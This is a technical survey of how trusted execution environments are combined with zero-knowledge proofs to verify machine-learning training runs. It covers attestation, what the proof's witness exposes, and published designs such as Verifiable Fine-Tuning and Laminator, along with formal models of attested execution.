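# Trusted execution environments in verifiable machine-learning training: what enclaves cost and what they do not guarantee

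## Enclaves, attestation, witnesses and proofs of training

Verifiable training, a field between machine learning and cryptography, aims to let a company show outsiders that a model's weights came from the data and training procedure the company names. The company publishes a short cryptographic object, called a proof of training, alongside the weights. A customer or auditor then runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof without seeing the data. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verifiable training from verifiable testing, which certifies a reported accuracy figure, and verifiable inference, which certifies a single prediction.

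A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and lets the hardware sign a statement of which code is running inside. Engineers combine TEEs with proofs of training because computing a proof requires secret material, which some machine has to hold during the computation. There is still dispute over how much protection a TEE adds, what it costs, and what happens to the claim about training when the TEE fails.

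### What a TEE isolates, and from whom

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read the memory of any program, and whoever controls the hypervisor, which lets one physical server host several virtual machines, can read the memory of every operating system on it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic initiative IC3, describes two properties of a TEE. Isolation means that even the kernel and the hypervisor can neither inspect nor alter the computation. Remote attestation means that a party on another machine can check signed evidence tying an output to the code that produced it.

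This threat model assumes an adversary that attacks through software, such as a compromised operating system or a curious cloud administrator. TEEs do not guarantee availability, so an operator can still switch the machine off. Side channels, such as a computation's timing or its pattern of page faults, also remain partly visible from outside.

Three kinds of TEE matter for training. The oldest is the enclave of Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached the market in 2015. A program sets aside a region of its memory, and the processor encrypts that region and decrypts it only inside the chip. The rest of the program stays outside, so a developer has to decide what goes in. Each call across the boundary slows the program, as does each memory page that the processor swaps out when protected memory runs short. The advantage is that the code that has to be trustworthy can be very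 small. Intel has dropped SGX from its consumer processors but kept it in its Xeon server line. Allen and colleagues explain that the original design guarded memory with a tree of integrity checks, which Intel replaced in the server version with deterministic encryption. This encryption scales to terabytes, but an unchanged value produces an unchanged ciphertext. The change gives up some resistance to an attacker with physical access to the memory.

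A confidential virtual machine puts a whole guest operating system inside the protected boundary, so existing training code runs without a rewrite. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Each virtual machine gets its own temporary key, which an encryption engine in the memory controller uses to encrypt everything the machine writes to memory. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, describes the same trade-off for TEEs generally. Bigger programs are more convenient to run, but the verifier must trust more code.

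Neither of these covers the graphics processor, where nearly all large-scale training happens. Nvidia introduced a confidential-computing mode for its GPUs with the Hopper generation (the H100). The mode requires a confidential virtual machine, whose protection it extends to the GPU across a PCIe connection that the design treats as untrusted. Nvidia documents little of how this works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it from driver code, patents and experiments in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The virtual machine encrypts its data and places it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. An engine on the GPU fetches and checks the data, then decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory. A firewall blocks the host from that region and from most control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's 16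 MB register space in four-byte steps with the mode switched on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what those fields are for.

Data inside the GPU are unencrypted, since the chip has to compute on them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists the H100's unencrypted memory among the chip's main weaknesses, along with the unprotected NVLink connections between GPUs, which force secure traffic between two H100s to go through the host. Gu and colleagues are less concerned about the memory, because probing it means opening the chip package, which would probably destroy the chip, and the threat model excludes such attacks. The links are harder to dismiss for training, where GPUs exchange gradients continually. The later Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink as well as PCIe, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing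 Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

### Attestation, step by step

Isolation alone does little for someone far away, who cannot tell a real TEE from a program imitating one. Attestation closes that gap. In outline:

1. The host loads code and initial data into the TEE, and the hardware computes a hash of what it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
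3. The code inside asks the hardware for a report. The hardware signs the measurement, the nonce and usually a short message that the running code has chosen, with a key that the chip guards and the vendor has endorsed.
4. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to the vendor's certificates, that the measurement equals the expected value, and that the nonce is the one it sent. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes these same checks; the nonce is there to stop a dishonest host from replaying an old report.
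5. If everything matches, the verifier releases what it was holding back, such as the decryption key for a dataset.

The code can put a fresh public key in the short message in step 3. The verifier can then encrypt data to that key, confident that only the attested TEE can decrypt it.

The procedure is longer for a GPU. Nvidia burns a secret identity key into each chip at manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its own firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. A verifier running inside the confidential virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates and uses an Nvidia service to check whether any have been revoked. It then compares the report, which can hold 64 measurements, with reference values from a second Nvidia service. The GPU's attestation therefore depends on a virtual machine that must itself be attested. For this reason, a remote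 party using the Blackwell system in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* checks a signed TDX report and a GPU report together, and the GPU releases its session keys only after that chain of reports validates.

A measurement identifies the code the host loaded but doesn't show whether that code is correct. A training script with a bug that skips every tenth batch has a valid measurement, and so does a script written to skip them on purpose. Russinovich and colleagues therefore make it part of the verifier's job to establish that the program implements the required property, which in practice means reading the source code or relying on someone who has. Bicakci gives the example of a language model that helps score grant applications. Attestation can establish which model and scoring rubric handled an application, but not whether the score was fair.

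A second limit, which matters more for training than for most uses, is that the hardware takes the measurement at launch, usually before the training set arrives. The report therefore does not identify the training data unless the attested program hashes the data it receives and includes that hash in the signed message.

### Commitments, statements and proofs

Suppose a company wants to convince an auditor that exactly 412 of the 1,000 salaries in a table exceed some threshold, without showing the table. (This adapts an example from Russinovich and colleagues, who use a database, its hash and a query.) The company first publishes a commitment, a short value $c = \mathsf{Com}(m; r)$ computed from the table $m$ and a random number $r$. The commitment fixes the table, because the company cannot later find a different table that fits the same $c$. It also hides the table, and the random number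 prevents an outsider from testing guesses at the table against $c$.

The statement is the public claim, here that the table behind $c$ contains 412 salaries above the threshold. The witness is the secret input that makes the statement checkable, here the table and $r$. The company, as prover, computes a proof from the statement and the witness. The auditor, as verifier, checks the proof against the statement without the witness.

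Soundness means that if the true count is 411, a prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a proof of 412 accepted. Proofs of training generally need a stronger property, which *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) calls knowledge soundness: anyone who produces an accepted proof must possess a valid witness. This is needed because a commitment can be much shorter than the data, so other tables may well match $c$ even though nobody could find them. Proving only that a matching table exists would therefore show almost nothing. Zero knowledge means that the auditor learns nothing about the salaries beyond the fact that the statement is true.

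To make such a proof, software first rewrites the statement as an arithmetic circuit $C$, built from operations such as addition and multiplication on whole numbers in a fixed range. The circuit outputs zero exactly when the public input $x$ and the witness $w$ fit together. Peng and colleagues then describe a proof system as three algorithms. One generates a proving key $PK$ and a verification key $VK$ from the circuit. The other two are

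$$\pi \leftarrow \mathsf{Prove}(PK, x, w), \qquad \text{accept or reject} \leftarrow \mathsf{Verify}(VK, x, \pi).$$

The witness $w$ is an input to $\mathsf{Prove}$ and is absent from $\mathsf{Verify}$.

### From a salary table to a training run

A proof of training has the same shape, with a training procedure in place of the salary count. Melissaris and colleagues, who work on XGBoost, a widely used method for training ensembles of decision trees, write the relation out in full. Dropping their notation for XGBoost, it is

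$$R = \{\, ((c_M, c_D),\,(M, D, r, \rho)) : c_M = \mathsf{Com}(M; r),\; c_D = \mathsf{Com}(D; \rho),\; M = \mathsf{Train}(D) \,\}.$$

The public part is a pair of commitments, $c_M$ to the model and $c_D$ to the data. The private part contains the model $M$, the dataset $D$ and the random numbers used to make the commitments. The proof shows that the prover has a model and a dataset matching those commitments, and that the declared procedure $\mathsf{Train}$ produces the model from the dataset.

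The equation $M = \mathsf{Train}(D)$ is hard to check because ordinary training uses floating-point arithmetic. Its results vary slightly between chips, compilers and rounding modes, so there is no single correct $M$ to check against. Melissaris and colleagues rewrote XGBoost in fixed-point arithmetic and report accuracy within 1% of the standard version.

For neural networks, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) allows a margin of error. Its proof covers the fine-tuning of a public language model and takes as public inputs a hash of the starting weights, a commitment to the dataset, and the hash of a manifest. The manifest is the published description of the data sources, sampler, optimizer settings and error tolerances that the run must follow. The circuit accepts an update that lies within the tolerance, which is the sum of two allowances, one for approximating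 the softmax function and one for rounding. The proof therefore shows that the weights follow from the declared procedure up to a stated error, which is a slightly looser claim than the equation above.

A commitment also makes later changes to the data detectable, but it does not show that the data were accurate to begin with. In the design of Akgül and colleagues, each committed example carries a record of its source and licence. The proof can enforce quotas on these labels but cannot establish that they are correct.

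### What the witness contains

The optimizer in that design is AdamW, a common refinement of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients. At step $t$, with weights $\theta_t$ and gradient $g_t$, it computes

$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \beta_2 v_t + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2,$$

and then shrinks the old weights slightly and moves them against the averaged gradient:

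$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t \lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta_t\, \hat m_{t+1} \big/ \bigl(\epsilon + \sqrt{\hat v_{t+1}}\bigr).$$

Here $m$ and $v$ are the running averages of the gradient and of its square, the hats mark a correction for the first few steps, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights shrink towards zero, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The manifest fixes the constants in public. To prove that one such step happened correctly, the prover needs as its witness:

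- the batch, meaning the training examples and their labels, plus their positions in the dataset and the hashes linking them to the commitment if the choice of batch is private;
- the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from the batch;
- the gradient $g_t$;
- the optimizer states $m$ and $v$, before and after the step;
- the weights before and after, wherever the trainer has published only their hashes;
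- the random numbers behind any hiding commitments.

The optimizer states are sensitive too, because anyone who holds two successive values of $m$ can rearrange the first equation into $g_t = (m_{t+1} - \beta_1 m_t)/(1-\beta_1)$ and recover the gradient of that batch, up to rounding. A real run repeats this for thousands of steps, so its witness amounts to a detailed record of everything the model saw.

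### Why zero knowledge does not protect the data from the prover's host

Formally, zero knowledge means that the exchange between prover and verifier reveals nothing to the verifier beyond the truth of the statement. The definition does not cover the memory of the machine that runs $\mathsf{Prove}$, and that machine takes the witness as an input. Allen and colleagues state that in the proof systems practitioners mostly use, the prover has to hold the full witness in the clear. Russinovich and colleagues likewise treat protection of the prover as a separate issue from zero knowledge.

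The design of Akgül and colleagues has this exposure. Their PyTorch add-on writes a transcript of every training step, with fixed-point copies of the tensors, and streams the witness to the proving software. An administrator who can read the memory of the machine at either end of the stream can get the training data, even though the proof still verifies and meets the mathematical definition of zero-knowledge.

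This matters when the trainer rents GPUs from a cloud provider, when a hospital supplies records that it will not show to the trainer's staff, or when the trainer outsources proving to a specialist. It does not matter if the trainer owns both the data and the hardware, because the host and the prover are then the same party. One cryptographic solution is a collaborative proof, in which several provers each hold a share of the witness and jointly compute one proof without any of them reassembling the witness. This replaces trust in one host with the assumption that the provers will not collude, and Allen and colleagues describe the overhead of joint computation as substantial. Running the trainer and the prover inside a TEE is more practical. The data owner releases the decryption key only after attestation, and the host handles ciphertext.

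Russinovich and colleagues argue that in some settings a TEE can replace a zero-knowledge proof, because it can run the check itself and sign the result, which is enough if the hardware is trustworthy. Akgül and colleagues disagree. They use the TEE to control data access and enforce settings, and the proof to verify the arithmetic, because they hold that TEEs alone cannot settle disputes about which data a trainer used. That seems too strong. An attested program that hashes its dataset and signs the hash together with the final weights would settle such a dispute for anyone who trusts the chip, so the disagreement is really about whether to trust the chip.

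### What "trust anchor" means

A trust anchor is the component that the other checks assume is trustworthy. Gu and colleagues use the term narrowly, for the root certificate in Nvidia's chain. No higher certificate can authenticate the root, so the verifier discards the copy that the GPU driver supplies and uses its own.

For training, trust in a TEE depends on the processor and the vendor's signing keys. Allen and colleagues would also include whoever guards the building, since server TEEs do not claim to withstand an attacker who can open the machine. A zero-knowledge proof depends on cryptographic assumptions instead. Russinovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cosmic ray that flips a bit undetected during the computation. The TEE may sign a wrong result with a valid signature, whereas a zero-knowledge proof computed through the same fault will fail to verify.

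If someone deliberately compromises the anchor, the checks keep passing, which makes this worse than a stray bit. Attackers have broken attestation on real hardware, and Allen and colleagues point out that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a TEE that does not exist. At step 5 of the attestation procedure, a data owner would see a good signature, the expected measurement and a fresh nonce, and would hand over the key. The forgery would not by itself decrypt a TEE that is already running.

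## Protocol designs that join an enclave to a training proof

Published designs that use an enclave and a training proof together are rare. The most detailed is Verifiable Fine-Tuning, which Akgül and colleagues released in October 2025. It requires a proof for every run and makes the enclave optional. The protocol covers LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's large weight matrices and trains two small ones beside each of them. The adapted layer computes $(W + BA)x$ instead of $Wx$, and only $A$ and $B$ change during training. A layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8 (the number of rows in $A$) has 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Checking the optimizer therefore takes much less computation, but the circuit still has to check the forward pass through the whole layer.

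### Five stages, from commitment to verification

The trainer starts by committing to the data. It hashes every example together with its label and metadata, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is the commitment $c_D$. To show later that an example belongs to the dataset, the trainer supplies the example's hash and the neighbouring hashes on the path to $c_D$, about 18 of them for the 200,000 pairs in the main English dataset. The trainer also publishes $h_0$, a hash of the starting weights, and $h_\Pi$, a hash of the manifest. A notary, such as a registry or a blockchain, can record all three before training begins, so nobody can rewrite the manifest after seeing how the run went.

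Each example in the commitment carries a hash of the preprocessing code, but nothing proves that this code produced the example. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) note in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that current pipelines across the field do not make the step from raw data to training set fully verifiable. An enclave could provide this proof by running the preprocessing and signing the resulting root, but Akgül and colleagues do not use theirs that way.

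In the sampling stage, the trainer draws batches in one of two modes. In public mode, a published seed and the step number determine the batch, so an auditor can recompute which examples the trainer should have used. The trainer also reveals the hashes that place those examples in the tree. Because an example's hash includes no random number, an outsider who can guess a record and its metadata exactly can confirm that the record is in the tree. In private mode, the proof shows that the examples belong to the committed dataset without revealing which ones they are.

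The third stage proves each update. The trainer runs the forward and backward pass with fixed-point copies of the numbers, and the circuit checks the batch against $c_D$, then the loss, the gradient and the AdamW update, all within the declared tolerance. Each step proof exposes a hash of the state before the step and a hash of the state after it.

Thousands of separate proofs would be cumbersome to check, so the fourth stage aggregates them. A recursion circuit takes two proofs, verifies both and outputs a single proof that it did so. Repeating this combines the proofs for all the steps of an epoch into one certificate, and then the certificates for all the epochs into one final proof $\pi$. Each epoch certificate also proves that quotas were met, such as a ceiling on medical examples.

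In the last stage, the auditor verifies $\pi$ against $h_0$, $h_\Pi$ and $c_D$. The reported verification time is under a fifth of a second on a laptop.

### How the hash chain and the manifest hash hold a run together

A pile of valid step proofs would not show that the steps belong to the same run, or that none is missing. Akgül and colleagues link them with a hash chain:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathsf{H}\bigl(h_t \,\|\, \mathsf{H}(\Delta_t) \,\|\, \eta_t \,\|\, \mathsf{meta}_t\bigr).$$

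Here $\|$ means concatenation, $\Delta_t$ is the update to the LoRA matrices, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $\mathsf{meta}_t$ holds the step number, the epoch, the schedule and a commitment to the batch. If a trainer deletes step 501, the recursion circuit cannot join the proofs for steps 500 and 502, because the first ends at $h_{501}$ and the second begins at $h_{502}$.

The formula omits the optimizer's running averages, which Akgül and colleagues commit to separately. The aggregation has to compare these commitments too, because otherwise a trainer could swap in different averages between two valid steps.

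The paper also defines $h_t$ inconsistently. Here it is a chained hash, but elsewhere it is $\mathsf{H}(\theta_t)$, a hash of the current weights. A customer, or anyone else who downloads the released weights, can recompute the plain hash and compare it with $h_T$. They cannot recompute the chained hash from the weights alone, because it depends on the entire history of the run. An implementation could carry both hashes and have the circuit link them, but the paper does not make clear which version the authors built.

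The circuit takes the manifest hash $h_\Pi$ as a public input and checks the AdamW settings, LoRA ranks, learning-rate schedule and error tolerances in its constants against it. A trainer who declares $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and runs with another value therefore cannot produce a valid proof. Akgül and colleagues tested this by altering $\beta_2$ and inserting spikes in the learning rate, and report that the proofs failed immediately.

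### Property cards

The optional enclave produces a property card, a term Akgül and colleagues take from *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024). Developers commonly publish a model card, a short document on a model's intended use, training and accuracy, which readers have to take on trust. A verifiable property card adds signed evidence for such claims.

Laminator relies on hardware alone for its evidence. It trains the model entirely inside an SGX enclave, using Gramine, a software layer that lets ordinary PyTorch code run there. When the training script opens a data file, Laminator reads the file into memory and hashes it in the same pass, so the host cannot present one file for hashing and another for training. After training, the enclave signs a statement containing hashes of the dataset, the training configuration and the finished model. The verifier keeps a list of approved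 enclave measurements and the claims each may support. For example, it rejects a claim about how a model was trained if the claim comes from an enclave approved only for evaluating accuracy.

Duddu and colleagues report that Laminator's hashing and signing add at most 0.32% to training time. For a two-million-parameter network trained on film reviews, this work added 122 milliseconds to about 59 hours. The baseline is the same training already running inside the enclave, so these figures exclude any time added by the enclave itself. Laminator has no zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier trusts the chip for everything, although Duddu and colleagues note that a card could include assurances from such proofs.

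Verifiable Fine-Tuning roughly divides the work between an enclave, which attests the training front end (the PyTorch add-on that records each step), the sampler and the manifest's constants, and a proof, which certifies the arithmetic. The two overlap because the proof's circuit also checks the constants. The enclave adds evidence of which program ran, and it could help with private sampling. A trainer who controls a hidden random seed can try many seeds and keep the run whose batches suit the trainer, and the proof for that run would verify. An attested sampler could draw the seed itself, but the host could still restart it until it drew a convenient seed, unless a notary recorded every start.

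The card links the enclave to the proof only weakly. In the experimental setup of Akgül and colleagues' Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the enclave attests its code and constants at start-up, before there are any trained weights. The paper does not describe a later signature over the transcripts or over $h_T$. Without one, a trainer could start the approved enclave, collect its attestation, and then produce the transcripts with other software. If the arithmetic were right, the proof would still verify, and the card would wrongly suggest that the approved enclave had recorded the run. Laminator avoids this by signing after the computation and including the output's hash in the signed message, and Verifiable Fine-Tuning could do the same.

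### What the enclave held, and the 3–6% result

Akgül and colleagues give two accounts of what is inside the enclave. In their method section, the TEE attests that witnesses "were produced inside an enclave", but in their experimental setup, activations and gradients stay outside the enclave unless otherwise noted, and the enclave only enforces the sampling policy and attests to the front end.

If training and witness generation both happen inside the enclave, the administrator of the training machine cannot read the batches or the gradients. If activations and gradients stay outside, the administrator can read them, and the enclave protects only the sampler and the settings from tampering.

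The second account is also hard to reconcile with the software. The front end exports the witness, so it must handle activations. The host probably computes them, passes them into the enclave and gets a transcript back. This reading fits a later remark by Akgül and colleagues, who warn that page swapping can cause jitter in witness handling and recommend pinning the enclave's memory and batching calls into it.

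Running the front end inside a TEE added 3–6% to wall-clock time, mostly from boundary calls, and left the proof overhead unchanged. The test machine was a workstation with 48 x86 cores, 256 GB of memory and one 80 GB GPU. The enclave almost certainly held only the front end and sampler, since the results do not mention moving activations or gradients inside it for this test. An SGX enclave cannot use the GPU, and moving a language model's forward and backward passes to a CPU would slow them by far more than 6%.

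It is less clear what the 3–6% is a percentage of. At rank 8, proving one step takes about 17 seconds on the larger GPU server. If "wall-clock" includes proving, the enclave might add between half a second and a second per step. If it covers only training, the enclave could add far less. *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its SGX enclave lengthens the work on one checkpoint from 51 to 63 milliseconds, an overhead of 24%, again mostly from boundary calls and paging. But the system makes a checkpoint only every 30 seconds, so the checkpoint work fills less than 0.3% of the interval.

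The 3–6% figure is also uncertain for other reasons. Verifiable Fine-Tuning is a preprint with no independent replication. Akgül and colleagues do not name the base model, and they identify the proof software only as a modern SNARK/STARK stack, which covers two large families of proof systems. They name the enclave as "Intel SGX or ARM CCA", but Arm's technology cannot run on the x86 workstation they describe. The step counts are also inconsistent, since one epoch over 200,000 pairs in batches of 64 is 3,125 steps, but the paper times its epoch certificates at 10,000. These problems don't undermine the protocol's design, but the 3–6% should count as a single unconfirmed report about a lightly used enclave.

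### Three places to put the witness

In any design of this kind, the designer must choose what to put in the TEE: only the sampler and policy code, those plus witness generation, or all of these plus proving. The table follows one training step under each choice. "Exposed" means plaintext exists where a machine's operator can read it, and "inside" means it exists only within the TEE.

| Point in the step | Only policy code in the TEE | Witness generation in the TEE, proving outside | Witness generation and proving in the TEE |
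|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of examples | Exposed once it leaves the sampler | Inside | Inside |
| Decrypted batch | Exposed | Inside | Inside |
| Activations and gradient | Exposed on host and GPU | Inside, if the TEE includes the GPU | Inside, if the TEE includes the GPU |
| Optimizer states and new weights | Exposed | Inside | Inside |
| Fixed-point transcript | Exposed | Inside | Inside |
| Transfer to the prover | Exposed on both machines | Encrypted, if the TEE encrypts it | Inside, or encrypted between two TEEs |
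| Prover's working memory | Exposed | Exposed | Inside |
| Transcript kept after the step | Exposed | Exposed if the prover keeps it | Encrypted, if only the TEE has the key |

### Only the sampler and policy code inside

In this arrangement, the sampler selects the examples inside the enclave and sends its choice to the host. The host decrypts the batch and sends it to the GPU, which computes the activations and the gradient. The optimizer then updates its running averages and the LoRA matrices in ordinary memory. If the front end is in the enclave, as in Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the tensors enter the enclave for conversion to fixed point and then go to the prover. The enclave briefly holds plaintext during this step, but the host already had access to all of it.

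This approach is attractive because the heaviest computation stays on an ordinary GPU. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps that advantage while moving more of the training into the enclave. It concerns differentially private training, which limits each example's influence on the gradient and adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. A CPU enclave generates the noise and holds the optimizer and model state. An untrusted GPU computes the gradients, and the enclave recomputes a random sample of the results to catch cheating.

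This protects the randomness, which matters because anyone who knew the noise could subtract it. The batch and its activations are still exposed on the GPU. Random checks are also weaker evidence than a proof of every step. If the enclave rechecks one step in ten, a GPU worker that falsifies a single step goes undetected nine times out of ten, though one that cheats often will soon be caught.

### Witness generation inside, proving outside

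In one design, the data owner sends encrypted examples to a TEE, which decrypts them, runs the forward and backward pass, updates the optimizer and writes the transcript. The training host has access only to ciphertext. For a language model, the TEE would need a GPU in confidential-computing mode. The method section of Verifiable Fine-Tuning suggests this arrangement, since it has witnesses produced in an enclave and an external proof.

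Encryption protects the transcript on the network after it leaves the enclave, but an ordinary prover has to decrypt it and hold the whole witness in memory. The design therefore hides the data from the company that hosts the training but exposes them to the company that hosts the proving. This suits a hospital that rents GPUs for training and computes proofs on its own servers, but it makes little sense if one cloud provider runs both machines.

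A compromised prover still cannot forge a result if the proof system is sound. *Prezta* (2026) makes this point about access control, where an outside service that computes proofs for a phone could at worst obtain a log of attempted accesses, but could not grant itself access. In a training run, though, a compromised prover could expose the training data.

A collaborative proof would keep that data from any single prover. Rahimi and Maddah-Ali (2021), in *Multi-Party Proof Generation in QAP-based zk-SNARKs*, split the work among $N$ servers so that up to $T$ of them together learn nothing about the secret. Each server does less than $1/(N-T)$ of the original prover's work, or less than a seventh with ten servers and protection against any three. A training enclave could divide the transcript into shares and encrypt one to each server, so the full witness would never exist in plaintext outside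 the enclave.

*SNARKChain* (2025), a design for a marketplace in proof computation, compares secret sharing with two alternatives: encrypting the witness so that it can be computed on while encrypted, and blinding each secret number with a random one. *SNARKChain* favors blinding because one untrusted worker can then produce the proof without further contact with the client. How well blinding would suit training is an open question, because a random offset passes easily through additions but not through products of two secret numbers, and a training step contains a great many such products.

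Proving is so much slower than training that a trainer may want to save the transcripts and prove them later, which creates another exposure while they are stored. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) measured this choice for proofs of what a language-model service charged its customers. For a request with eight model calls, postponing the proofs until an audit cut the protocol's foreground time from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds but barely changed the total work. The service saves the witness first under both schedules, but if it defers the proofs, it has to keep the witness until the audit.

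A trainer who defers proofs would likewise have to protect stored batches and gradients for weeks or months. Even prompt proving can leave copies, since Akgül and colleagues found that streaming witnesses to many parallel provers saturated their disks. Some audit schemes also require long retention. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which auditors can ask new questions about the committed dataset and weights after training, so the provider must keep both.

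### Witness generation and proving inside

If the prover also runs in the TEE, its inputs are no longer exposed in its memory. Companies that compute proofs for blockchain applications sell this as "private proving". Phala's *What is Private Proving?* defines it as generating proofs inside a TEE so that even the prover's operator cannot see the inputs. Succinct runs such a service on hardware that Phala supplies. Succinct's prover, SP1, is a zkVM, which proves the execution of an ordinary compiled program, so the developer does not have to write a circuit by hand.

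According to Succinct's *TEE Private Proving*, the client sends encrypted inputs directly to an application in the TEE and stores the program in ordinary cloud storage. The TEE fetches the program, runs it on the inputs, generates the proof and releases only the proof. If this design were used for one step of fine-tuning, the program would be the training code, and the inputs would be the batch, the current LoRA matrices and the optimizer states. The program would compute the activations and the gradient inside the TEE, where the prover would read them. Between steps, the matrices and optimizer states would have to stay in the TEE or be encrypted before leaving it.

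The client's protection depends on reaching the genuine TEE. The TEE application manages the certificate for the encrypted connection, which should keep Succinct from intercepting the inputs. Enabling private proving takes one extra line of code, but the documentation describes separate procedures for checking the certificate and the running code, and a client that skips them is trusting Succinct rather than the hardware.

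This design has not yet been demonstrated for training. Lee's *Upgrading the Succinct Prover Network* lists payments, currency exchanges, identity checks and financial records as uses. Lee's announcement, which Succinct published on 8 October 2025, describes the service as ready for production, but the service's documentation describes it as a private beta for enterprise customers. A test by Zhou of Phala, which Succinct funded, found an overhead below 20% for complex programs on an Nvidia H200. Fine-tuning would be a much heavier load than most of these workloads. The prover in Verifiable Fine-Tuning needs about 24 GB of memory for a single step at rank 8, whereas the SGX machine in the authorship study had 128 MiB of protected memory. A confidential virtual machine with a GPU is therefore a more realistic place to run such a prover than a small enclave.

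Phala also describes a product called SP1-2FA, which produces a zero-knowledge proof and a TEE attestation in parallel. An error in the proof circuit would not be enough to get a false result accepted, because the TEE's result would disagree. Unlike private proving, SP1-2FA runs the prover outside the TEE, so the prover's operator can read the witness.

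## Formal analysis: which guarantees rest on the enclave and which on the proof

A verifier who demands both an attestation and a proof, as SP1-2FA allows, has two checks on the arithmetic. Many other facts about a training run that a customer might want to know have only one check, and a few have none. To determine which facts have which checks, we need to state precisely what an attestation establishes when the hardware works perfectly.

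### The attested-execution model

Pass, Shi and Tramèr, in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, provide such an account. They replace every genuine secure processor in the world with a single imaginary trusted party, $\mathcal{G}_{\mathsf{att}}$. It holds the manufacturer's signing key $\mathsf{msk}$ and gives the matching public key to anyone who asks. A machine with a secure processor can install a program $\mathsf{prog}$ and receives a random identifier $\mathsf{eid}$ for the new enclave. It can then run the enclave on as many inputs as it likes. For each input, the trusted party computes

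$$(\mathsf{outp}, \mathsf{mem}') = \mathsf{prog}(\mathsf{inp}, \mathsf{mem}), \qquad \sigma = \mathsf{Sign}_{\mathsf{msk}}(\mathsf{idx}, \mathsf{eid}, \mathsf{prog}, \mathsf{outp}),$$

where $\mathsf{idx}$ labels the session. It keeps the new memory $\mathsf{mem}'$ for the next call and returns the output with the signature $\sigma$. The machine's owner carries messages in and out, but can neither read the memory nor change the computation.

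The signature does not cover the input, so a training program has to output the hashes of its data, starting weights, manifest and final weights ($c_D$, $h_0$, $h_\Pi$ and $h_T$). A signature on those four hashes is a full claim about a run, at least for someone who has read the program and trusts the chip.

The persistent memory lets the enclave enforce a limit across queries. In an example from Pass and colleagues, a hospital places a database on a cloud server and lets analysts query it. Each answer uses up part of a privacy budget, and the enclave rejects further queries once the budget runs out. Pass and colleagues prove that nobody could build this from perfect program obfuscation, or from secure hardware tokens that keep no memory between uses.

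The model describes what chip designers aim for. Pass and colleagues don't claim that any existing processor meets it, and they leave each vendor to state which attackers its chip resists. They say SGX does not defend against attackers who measure timing or watch which memory pages the enclave swaps. *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) is closer to real designs. It gives machine-checked proofs that an idealized enclave platform provides integrity, confidentiality and secure measurement, and that models of SGX and MIT's Sanctum processor conform to that platform under certain assumptions about the attacker. Because the proofs are about models, they don't rule out a flaw in a manufactured chip.

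Pass and colleagues prove that two people cannot safely compute every function together if only one of them owns a secure processor and security has to hold whatever other protocols are running at the same time. This is counterintuitive because the processor acts as a trusted party that will run any program. The obstacle is that every protocol shares the same signing key, so the person without a processor can show an attestation to strangers as evidence that someone with a genuine chip took part. An auditor of a training run wants this lasting evidence, but a company that wants to be able to deny taking part would need the additional public setup that Pass and colleagues introduce for that purpose.

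### Sealed-glass proofs: an enclave that leaks everything

Side channels make an enclave's confidentiality less believable than its integrity. *Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studies what an enclave can still do without confidentiality. In its model, the enclave executes its program correctly and attests to the result, but other processes on the same host can see the program's secrets and state, and only the attestation key stays secret.

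An enclave that leaks its data but still signs correct results can replace a zero-knowledge proof when the prover owns the secrets. If a company fine-tunes a model on its own data and its own server, only the company can see the leaked data, and outsiders still get only the signed output. Tramer and colleagues used this idea to build a marketplace for software vulnerabilities from SGX and a smart contract. If a hospital trains a model on its records on a rented server, the same leak exposes those records to the cloud operator, even though the signed statement about the training run remains correct.

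The secrecy of the key is a strong assumption. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) points out that SGX holds its attestation key in a "quoting enclave", whose memory is open to the same side channels. An attacker who extracts that key can sign anything.

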